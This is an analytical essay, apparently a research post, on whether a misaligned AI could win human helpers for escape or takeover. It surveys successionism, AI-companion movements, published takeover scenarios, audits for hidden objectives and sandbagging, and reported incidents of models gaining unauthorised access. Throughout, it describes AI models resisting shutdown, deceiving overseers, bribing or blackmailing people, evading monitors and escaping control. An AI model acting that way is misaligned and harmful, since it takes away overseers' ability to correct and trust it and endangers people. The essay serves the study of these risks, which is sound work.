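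In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. He made his case to colleagues and then to the press, and said he had invited a lawyer to his home to talk to the model. Google suspended him and later dismissed him. Nobody has shown that LaMDA had any hidden goal, but it convinced him even though it was far less capable than today's systems. However, Lemoine argued for the model's interests openly, and an ally who does that would be little help with a secret plan.

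### Attachment to one AI

The best-known campaign on behalf of an AI system was motivated by users' affection for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found unusually warm. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, some wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

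Such a campaign would help an AI that was trying to avoid being shut down. The users needed no instructions, and for six months they got what they asked for. But they were making an ordinary complaint to a company about its product, and nothing suggests that their protests served any plan of GPT-4o's. Their second protest failed, which shows how little a devoted group can do when the developer has made up its mind and none of the group works there.

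Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), based largely on online posts, describes a stranger kind of attachment. Some users, mostly of GPT-4o, formed close partnerships with chatbot personas that talked about spirals, recursion and awakening. The users helped the personas by posting "seeds" (prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot), publishing manifestos for AI rights, and carrying messages between personas, sometimes in codes that people couldn't easily read.

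These users gave time and in some cases their reputations, which is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. It is still weak evidence about knowing allies. Observers find the people who post publicly about their AI companions, and there is no way to tell from the essay how many others tried the same prompts and lost interest. The users also seem to have believed that the personas were benevolent. And a persona can spread without any scheme behind it, because texts that move people to copy them will multiply.

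### Bargains and threats

An AI could also recruit people with the promises and threats that Karnofsky mentions. Paid or coerced accomplices don't need to sympathize with AI, so their supply doesn't depend on how popular any doctrine is.

Money works best for small jobs with immediate payment. An administrator who deletes a log for $50,000 can check her bank balance before she does it. A large reward after the AI has won is much harder to offer, because she cannot enforce the promise once the AI no longer needs her. Suppose the AI promises her $10 million, and she thinks it has a 20% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10% chance of paying. The promise has an expected value of $200,000, before accounting for the risk of prison or of the AI harming her family. A promise would be worth more to her from an AI with a long record of keeping its word, or from one she already expected to win. Kulveit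 counts the wish to be on the winning side among the pressures towards successionism, and that wish could also lead people who never adopt the doctrine to help.

Threats take few resources to make, but a blackmail victim wants the AI to lose. He will do the minimum, and if he decides that confessing is less bad than obeying, he becomes a witness. Neither he nor the bribed administrator would improvise on the AI's behalf or warn it about an audit unless the deal covered it, so they lack much of what makes a committed ally valuable. They can still do tasks that a dupe would refuse because the tasks have no innocent explanation.

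### How many people hold such views

Surveys have asked related questions. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Respondents considered an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels, and said how far they agreed that it should have various rights. Among the public, 49% agreed with computing rights, such as updates, access to energy and self-development, compared with 35% of the researchers.

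Those are close to what a misaligned AI would want from helpers. But respondents were answering as if they were confident of something few of them believed. The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The public's average was 16%, so a minority must have put it much higher, and an AI would look for sympathisers in that minority. Many respondents were also wary of such systems. Among the public, 59% agreed that they would be more dangerous to humanity than AI systems without subjective experience, as did 46% of the researchers.

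Attachment doesn't seem to lead most people to strong views on AI rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports on 353 Americans who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support. Asked which statement was closest to their own view, 38% said that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, and 34% said that no AI should have legal rights, however capable. Only 8%, about 28 people, said that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans'. The rest weren't sure.

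How researchers recruit respondents can also affect the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative US sample with people recruited through Prolific, a platform that many academic studies use. The two groups were closely matched on age and sex, but their answers differed substantially.

Direct evidence on successionism is much thinner. At the end of his talks, de Garis used to ask the audience whether humanity should build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk that they would decide to wipe humanity out. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He doesn't say how many people voted, and people who attend such talks aren't typical. Even a yes vote only shows support for building something risky. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch gives his own forecast, not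 based on a poll, that 1–10% of humans will willingly tolerate an economy that gradually replaces them with AI.

If Critch's range applied to AI companies, the chance that a team of 50 included at least one such person would be about 39% at the low end and more than 99% at the high end. That would seriously weaken the argument that the AI would find no ally in the posts it needed. But tolerating a gradual change that nobody seems to be directing is very different from falsifying logs at work. If only one in 50 of those who tolerated the change would falsify logs, potential allies would make up between 0.02% and 0.2% of staff, and the team's chance of including one would fall to between 1% and about 10%. None of these surveys asked whether people would help an AI escape its developer, so any such figure, including one in 50, is a guess.

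### Whether an AI could talk people into it

An AI with too few human allies might try to win people over. Experiments since 2024 leave little doubt that conversation with an AI can change what people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

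Later experiments tested political persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

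All three studies measured what people said they believed, and none tested whether they would risk a job or break a law. A voter who moves 4 points towards a candidate may still be unwilling to work for her campaign. The conspiracy experiment is also a doubtful guide, because the AI was arguing for the truth and had evidence to support it.

Average effects may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose months of conversation would turn one user in 100,000 into a committed ally. An AI with 100 million users would gain 1,000 allies, while a study with 77,000 participants would include fewer than one on average, even if it ran for months instead of minutes. So the experiments can't rule out a small number of extreme conversions, and the cases in Lopez's essay suggest that some happen. But the 1,000 converts would be scattered across the population, and the chance of finding one in a particular team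 of 50 would be about 0.05%. Most of them could rent servers or publish manifestos, but people the AI had deceived could do the same.

### Most sympathisers want a good successor

The main reply to the case for allies starts from what these people want. Faggella wants a *worthy* successor. In a January 2026 conversation for the NonZero Newsletter, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed the traits such a successor should have and the succession scenarios to avoid. Sutton told Patel that people should want any change to be voluntary and not imposed on them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. The research group Forethought makes a case for handing important decisions to AIs that would revise their values after careful moral reflection.

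A misaligned AI would probably fail these tests. Suppose training has left it wanting to maximise some internal score for as long as possible, with no interest in consciousness, wisdom or anyone's consent. It could truthfully tell Faggella that it was very intelligent, but to get his help it would also have to persuade him, falsely, that it was wise and that its future would be full of valuable experience. If Anyone Builds It argues that this would be the usual case. On its account, a superintelligence built soon might not be conscious in the ways that count, and even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds. Successionists who helped such an AI would lose the future they hoped for, along with everyone else.

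The reply is even stronger for people who help the AI out of concern or affection. Most of them probably believe the AI is gentle, so if it intends to take power, they are helping it unknowingly.

The reply about successionists shows that the AI would still need to deceive most of its ideological allies, but it doesn't show that they would all be unknowing. An engineer might know that an AI has developed goals its makers would reject and that it intends to end human control, yet copy it to an outside server because it has falsely convinced him that it will fill the galaxy with joy. He has been duped about its goals, but he is also a committed ally, because he knows that they conflict with human control and helps because he endorses the AI. Telling him the truth might change his mind, as it would with any dupe, but he has knowingly betrayed his employer, and a check on his loyalty might have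 revealed that risk in advance.

### Allies the AI would not need to deceive

Some people ask so little of an AI that a misaligned one could satisfy them without deceiving them. De Garis's ranking of the two tragedies depends on whether artilects come into existence, not on whether they would be kind. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, has written that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy, and that people should help this along. An AI that covered the galaxy in machinery to raise its internal score would capture a great deal of energy, so anyone who took that principle literally would have no reason to object. Most people who repeat the principle, though, probably imagine a future with more life in it.

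In other cases the AI and its helper want the same thing for different reasons. A misaligned AI would want its developer not to delete or retrain it, and so would a user who loves it or an activist who thinks deletion is killing. The AI could be truthful about that wish and simply leave out what it planned to do afterwards, and some devoted users might not ask. A few might help even if they knew the plan, out of loyalty to the AI itself, much as some parents hide a son from the police.

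The reply doesn't apply to accomplices who act for money or out of fear, since they don't need to think well of the AI. It also doesn't apply to people who want to see humanity harmed and would help because of the danger. Both groups would be unpleasant to rely on, but the AI could tell them the truth.

Nobody knows how many people belong to these groups, and the AI would have trouble finding out too. Developers and AIs can easily identify successionists who speak at symposia, but most of those speakers support succession only under certain conditions. People who support it unconditionally have more reason to keep quiet. Vox's reporter could attend Faggella's New York event only if she agreed to name nobody but the keynote speakers, because the attendees knew that even the milder view was taboo.

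## What published takeover scenarios assume about human helpers

In most of the best-known stories about an AI takeover, the people who help the AI think it is safe or useful, and they learn the truth too late or never. Only one, de Garis's war over artilects, clearly requires many people to side with the machines knowing the danger.

The other stories are more recent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the story of an AI named Prometheus, which Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man*. Christiano described two slower disasters in *What failure looks like* (2019), and Karnofsky published his essay on Cold Takes in 2022. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a forecast that runs almost month by month and has two endings. In the same year, Kulveit and several co-authors published the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*,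 and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told the story of an AI named Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Scenario | Main helpers | What they believe | When they learn the truth | Does it need knowing allies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis, artilect war | Cosmists, who want to build artilects | Artilects are worth the risk of extinction | They know the risk from the start | Yes |
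| Nautilus, Prometheus | Hired staff, scientists, voters | They are working for, or voting for, ordinary companies and parties | Never, within the story | It needs a team that knows the secret, but the team directs the AI |
| *What failure looks like* | Investors, officials and firms that rely on AI | The systems are doing their jobs | Perhaps never, or when the systems stop obeying | No |
| Cold Takes | People who rent servers, or who give in to threats | Depends on how the AI recruits them | Some know from the start | No, because the AI has other options |
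| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Company leaders, officials, generals, workers | The AI is safe enough | In 2030, as it kills them | No |
| Sable | Its developer, and people who want cures for a plague | AI is the best hope of a cure | Too late to stop it | Probably not |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nearly everyone who uses AI to compete | Using AI pays | Gradually, if at all | No |

The table shows what informed writers find plausible, but it can't show how often anything would happen, partly because a detailed story is nearly always unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that describing a specific course of events is useful even if it is improbable.

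A feature that many stories share could be likely even if each story is unlikely. But these writers didn't work independently. Karnofsky refers his readers to Christiano's post for more detail, and most of the recent writers belong to the same fairly small community of people worried about AI. They were also trying to convince sceptics. *AI 2027* deliberately doesn't depict an AI that can talk anyone into betraying their country, because readers tend to doubt such claims. Its AI succeeds through ordinary lobbying and office politics instead. A writer might leave out human traitors for the same reason, so knowing allies could be rarer in the stories than in a real takeover.

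### Karnofsky's four ways to recruit people

Karnofsky's essay uses "human allies" for very different helpers, recruited through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises. His example of a promise is that the AIs will probably end up in charge somehow and will treat the recruit better when they do.

Of the four methods, only that promise requires the AI to tell people what it wants. Someone who accepts it knows what he is helping, whether he is an accomplice who does it for the better treatment or a committed ally who would like to see the AIs in charge. A blackmail victim knows that something is wrong, but the threat needn't reveal who is making it or why. A chief executive who receives compromising photographs and an order to approve a contract might blame a rival company. People the AI has deceived are unknowing helpers. Manipulation could produce any of these kinds of helper,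 since flattery might lead an engineer to skip a check today or, over many months, to hope that the AI wins.

The AIs in Karnofsky's essay would need people to help them set up an "AI headquarters", his term for a place where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They would have little need for human intellectual work, because there would be so many of them. Karnofsky assumes that the first advanced AIs are about as capable as skilled humans, and he estimates that their developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year with the computing power it used to create them. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google. To get their headquarters, the AIs could give a recruit valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask him to rent servers and buy property with the proceeds. He could do all of this knowing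 no more than the contractor who thinks he works for a trading firm.

Karnofsky also suggests another method for most of the jobs he gives to allies. The AIs could exploit security holes in their developer's servers and appear to be busy earning the company money while using its server farm as their headquarters. Everyone who kept the server farm running would then be helping unknowingly. A footnote adds that an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the payment itself. Allies are more prominent in his second version of the story, in which humans have cautiously restricted advanced AI to a small share of the world's computers. In that version, a single AI hacks enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits a few people, who end up running a huge number of AIs. A finance business used as cover might fool even these recruits, as well as outsiders.

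Unknowing helpers could build the AIs' headquarters, but knowing helpers matter more in protecting it once it exists. Karnofsky thinks it would be clear by then that the AIs there wanted autonomy, were gathering resources and had done some unethical things, though the full scale of the threat might stay unclear. Anyone who stayed loyal to the headquarters would therefore know a good deal. Other people might hesitate to attack it because it had weapons and human allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs might also gain control of real military forces by threatening political leaders, or make a deal with a government to defend their territory.

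Karnofsky calls this part of the essay speculative. He offers the methods as examples, without ranking them by likelihood, to show that AIs would have some way of avoiding shutdown. So the essay gives more support to the view that an AI could manage without humans knowingly helping it than to any view about whether it would.

### The committee vote in AI 2027

The race ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed of these stories, and it names no human who knowingly sides with the misaligned AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research. By September 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 wants to keep gaining knowledge and influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

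Then OpenBrain catches Agent-4. An older system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team writes a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

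The most valuable help in the story therefore comes after the warning. The six people in the majority have heard the case against Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. None of the six wants a misaligned AI to win, and they presumably think they are serving their country. They are unknowing helpers who took a risk they had been told about, though some may be close to wilful blindness. If one of them had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and if two had, it would have gone the other way. Few people later in the story affect the outcome as much.

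After the vote, far more people start to help. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and senior officials spend hours a day talking to it. Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, so they reluctantly let it run more of their own weapons. Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. High pay attracts workers to special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a joint successor as part of a peace deal, and both governments accept. People grow more confident with each week that passes without treachery. In mid-2030 the new AI releases biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

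AI 2027 also includes other kinds of helper. Agent-5 may blackmail an especially stubborn official if it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. Its one knowing ally is the Chinese AI, which recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The only person in the story who wants to free an AI is an AI rights activist invented by OpenBrain's safety staff. They test Agent-3 by pretending that the activist has sneaked into the building and wants to put Agent-3 on an unmonitored computer.

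AI 2027 has China steal an earlier system, Agent-2, with the help of an employee who has administrator access and is "friendly, coerced, or unwitting". It doesn't specify which, and the theft works the same way in each case. OpenBrain's staff later have to get security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. The checks miss a spy, whom investigators catch only by wiretapping employees, and neither the checks nor the wiretaps would have found anything wrong with six loyal committee members.

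Two other stories from 2025 also rely on misplaced trust. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years*, researchers at a company named OpenEye hand more and more of their work to U3, a model that hides its goals from them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and causes a plague of cancers. People respond by giving AI more computing power to look for cures, which serves Sable's goals. They would have an excellent reason to do this even if they were somewhat suspicious of AI.

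### Disasters without recruitment

*What failure looks like* describes disasters in which AI systems don't have to ask people for help. In Christiano's first disaster, people help the systems by relying on them. It happens because machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. AI systems in law enforcement reduce complaints and make people feel safe, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect on the world.

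It is hard to say when these helpers learn the truth. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many vaguely sense that something has, but educated people argue in good faith about whether things are getting better or worse, because for a while everyone really is getting richer. Even people who have worked out what is happening have reason to continue, since a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

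In Christiano's second disaster, some AI systems do seek influence. At first they make themselves useful and look as harmless as possible, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger but not know how large it is. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures that humans can't reverse. Humans may also lose control more quietly, when a military leader gives an order and the machines ignore it.

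Christiano mentions sympathisers in brackets, saying that the catastrophe might be hard to tell apart from ordinary conflict because many humans are likely to be sympathetic to AI systems. So he expects potential allies, but his account doesn't depend on them. Someone who thinks allies matter could fairly reply that they would matter in open fighting, which Christiano barely discusses.

*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, since its scenario doesn't need a power-seeking AI. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in those roles, the pressure to serve them weakens, and companies and states that insist on keeping humans in charge lose out to those that don't. A manager may understand and dislike this process but still replace her staff with AI because her competitors will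 do it anyway. The paper is therefore weak evidence that helpers would be fooled, though it describes a way for humans to lose control without AI having any committed human allies.

### The war over artilects

De Garis gives knowing supporters the largest part, but even in his story no AI recruits them. His Cosmists want to build godlike machines called artilects and his Terrans want to prevent it, so the war between them may start before any artilects exist. Household robots become clever enough to alarm people, and political parties form around the question. Opponents then start assassinating the heads of companies that build artificial brains and burning down robot factories. The Terrans eventually seize a world government and try to exterminate the Cosmists, believing it will be too late once artilects exist, but the Cosmists have anticipated this and have their own weapons.

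The Cosmists can't know what an artilect would want. De Garis expects artilects to be built with methods modelled on evolution, which would make them too complex to predict. So Cosmists accept a risk to everyone's lives, though some may be sure that artilects would be kind or would leave the planet. They come closer to a mass movement of committed allies than anyone else in these stories, but they are committed to building a kind of machine and don't know any particular machine's plans.

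Without Cosmists there would be no war in de Garis's scenario, but artilects might still be built, since he thinks profit and military rivalry would also drive the work. A family that bought a cleverer robot every few years would fund the research without taking any view on who should dominate the planet.

### When a human directs the AI

Tegmark's story also depends on people who know an AI is involved. A small team of researchers, the Omegas, builds Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. They first have it do small online jobs through accounts in fictitious names, and it soon earns them $1 million a day. They then use it to expand into films, new technology, news channels and election campaigns.

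Many people help without knowing it. The Omegas hire screenwriters as cover, to explain where all the films come from. Engineers build and run data centres that they think are ordinary commercial ones. Scientists receive research reports written by Prometheus and believe colleagues at other sites wrote them. The story illustrates well how someone could divide a takeover into harmless jobs, but the plan belongs to the Omegas. As far as we know from the story, Prometheus does what they ask, so the screenwriters and engineers are helping the Omegas, not a misaligned AI.

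*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, analyses the danger that someone could use AI to seize power. People attempting this have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer people. Such a leader knows what is going on, but he isn't the AI's helper, because he is directing it for his own ends. He is therefore no evidence that people would knowingly serve an AI with goals of its own.

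The Forethought paper also discusses secret loyalties, which are harder to classify. Suppose someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. The officials who install it unknowingly help the man who trained it. Most of what they see would be the same if the model had picked up its hidden goals by accident.

A leader may also be wrong about who is in charge. According to Leonardo Impett's review *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would escape the Omegas' control sooner or later. The Omegas guard against this by keeping Prometheus off the internet and refusing to build robotic factories that it could control. But they also follow its plan for growth, hire people to carry out the plan and take its advice on whom to bribe. If Prometheus had secret goals that this plan served, the Omegas would be its most useful unknowing helpers while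 acting exactly as they do in the story.

Later in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagines how Prometheus might get out. It chooses a member of the team whose wife has recently died and shows him a simulation of her. He connects her old laptop, hoping to make the simulation more like her, and Prometheus uses the laptop to escape. He knows he is dealing with an AI and breaking a rule, but he thinks he is getting his wife back.

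## Whether helpers would find out, and what they would do then

In most of the takeover stories, the AI's helpers learn the truth too late for it to matter. Whether real helpers would do better depends on how hard it is to find a hidden goal and on what people do once somebody has found one. Researchers have begun to test directly how hard hidden goals are to find, but most of the evidence on how people respond comes from cults and frauds.

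### Experts looking for a planted secret

Researchers can score an audit only if they already know what it should find, so they train a model to have a secret and ask other people to look for it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that grade an AI's answers during training, to please them. One invented flaw was a tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could examine its internals and search its training data, which discussed the flaws, while the team that failed could only talk to it.

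The contractor who rents servers for an AI is in a worse position than the fourth team, which at least knew there was something to find.

One model and four teams is a very small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. When it could only chat with the model, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to generate many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58%.

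Results varied widely around those averages. By chatting, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Models that had learned their secret from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples, and the best tools lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 is now far behind the best models, so a current investigator would probably do better, though a current model might also be better at hiding its secret.

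Investigators can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide an ability, rather than a goal, by deliberately doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, and the other three were innocent but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four specialists spent 160 person-hours on the models and judged only one correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed on purpose and accusing all three innocent ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

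On average, the specialists did slightly worse than random guessing. But the exercise had only one investigating team, and its opponents had built the models specifically to fool it. A goal that arose by accident might be easier to find. The specialists also found that training a model on a single correct answer was enough to restore its full ability. This worked better for restoring ability than for identifying which models were hiding it, because models that weren't hiding anything sometimes improved too.

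For a helper, the false alarms may matter more than the misses. If experts wrongly flag systems this often, an executive who hears that her company's AI has failed an audit can reasonably doubt the audit.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Real audits are harder to score, because nobody knows the answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present in all settings and has gone unnoticed. The argument relies on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on its tests of their alignment.

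The combined strength of these four grounds depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose that, for one in three concealing models, each ground would look as reassuring as it would for a model with nothing to conceal. If the grounds are independent, all four will mislead Anthropic about only 1 concealing model in 81. If the same third of models can get past all four by recognising tests, the figure is 1 in 3. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can reassure only readers who already trust Claude.

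METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

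The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. METR has sometimes had better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

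More access might not be enough, because the methods for measuring alignment are immature. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game them. Developers also admit to gaps, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing each fall short.

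None of this is evidence that Anthropic's models are misaligned. But an engineer whose company uses one has probably read at most a summary of a report, and even the full text didn't settle the matter for METR. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as the models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same.

### Ordinary people and a deceptive AI

People without special tools are poor at spotting other people's lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies of about 24,000 people, who on average told lies from truths 54% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. People also struggle to tell whether they are talking to a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, which had instructions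 to play a humanlike character. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

A trivia experiment comes closer to a helper's situation. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put 75 university students into teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant for 25 rounds of questions. In each round, the players gave their own answers, saw the assistant's, and then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those who answered correctly.

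For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. Then, without the students' knowledge, it began trying to harm the team. It decided when to lie by using a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, in a round where that player was wrong.

The researchers tried two versions of the attack. The better one clearly lowered the teams' scores, while the effect of the other could have been due to chance. The students learned to distrust the assistant, and under the better attack they gave its answers fewer and fewer points, but by then it had already done much of its damage.

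The students had a large advantage over most helpers because they saw the right answer after every round of the game. The contractor sees only that his servers run and the client pays, and he may never learn what the servers were for. The students also distrusted the assistant because it made mistakes, and there is no sign that they realized it was hostile. A misaligned AI that did good work for its helpers would not give them that reason to distrust it.

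Some people are wary of AI from the start. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment, from before ChatGPT, in which pairs of players repeatedly chose to cooperate with or betray each other. A bot that posed as a person got its partners to cooperate more often than real people did. When players knew it was a bot, they cooperated with it less than with a human, although its strategy was better for both sides. Telling them that people did better by treating the bot as human had no effect.

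People are probably less wary now that they use chatbots every day. But the result gives a misaligned AI a good reason to pose as a human client, and it suggests that telling workers when an AI is directing them, as Bhatt proposes, would affect what they do.

### Misconduct that developers caught

So far the evidence favours the view that helpers wouldn't know. The best evidence against it is that people caught and publicly reported many cases of misconduct by AI models in 2025 and 2026. METR's progress report for June 2026 had enough cases to plot them on a chart by how far the AI knowingly overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it was.

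Anthropic's search for such cases shows how thoroughly a developer can look. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

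Even mediocre monitoring is likely to catch a plot that runs for long enough. If a developer has a 10% chance of catching a plot in any given month, the plot has about a 28% chance of lasting a year (0.9^12) and an 8% chance of lasting two. A plan that needs many helpers for years would therefore probably be discovered before it finished, unless the AI could keep the monthly risk of detection very low.

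A misaligned AI might avoid discovery by doing nothing suspicious. Each of Anthropic's four incidents left a record because a model broke into something, but a schemer waiting for a better opportunity would leave no such record. The search for such incidents also used Claude to check Claude, which works only if Claude reports honestly on itself.

Detection can be slow as well. The fourth incident happened in January, seven months before Anthropic found it. Monitoring can also fail for ordinary reasons. In the summer's largest case, a group of about 1,200 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitors weren't running during those tests.

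Catching an AI doing something wrong doesn't reveal its goals. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the institute and Anthropic studied newer models. Both found that the newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

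The published cases are good evidence that helpers of a careless AI would find out, perhaps within months. They are much weaker evidence about a careful one, and they don't show how many incidents remain undiscovered.

### People who have read the warnings

By the autumn of 2026, anyone who followed the news had heard that AI agents could misbehave. METR's president testified on the subject at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" and published the text as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Companies kept using AI agents. If one of those agents turns out to be misaligned, its users will have been warned, so it may seem odd to call them unknowing.

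But someone who has heard general warnings about AI systems may still not know that the particular system they are helping is misaligned. Similarly, people who fall for a fraudulent email have usually heard of such emails but don't realize that this one is a fraud.

An office manager might read about the Hugging Face attack, think that perhaps one AI agent in twenty would do something similar, and still let an agent handle her firm's contracts. Like the engineer who deploys a model despite Carlsmith's 25% estimate, she would know the risk but wouldn't be wilfully blind. The warnings would make her more blameworthy, but she would know no more about the agent than before.

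She would become wilfully blind if the agent began opening accounts she hadn't asked for and she switched off the alerts because she thought it was probably misbehaving and didn't want to find out.

People can also trust a model after taking the warnings seriously. Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, is an expert on how models fail. Posting as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If he turned out to be wrong about a current model, he would have helped it unknowingly despite having spent years looking for this problem.

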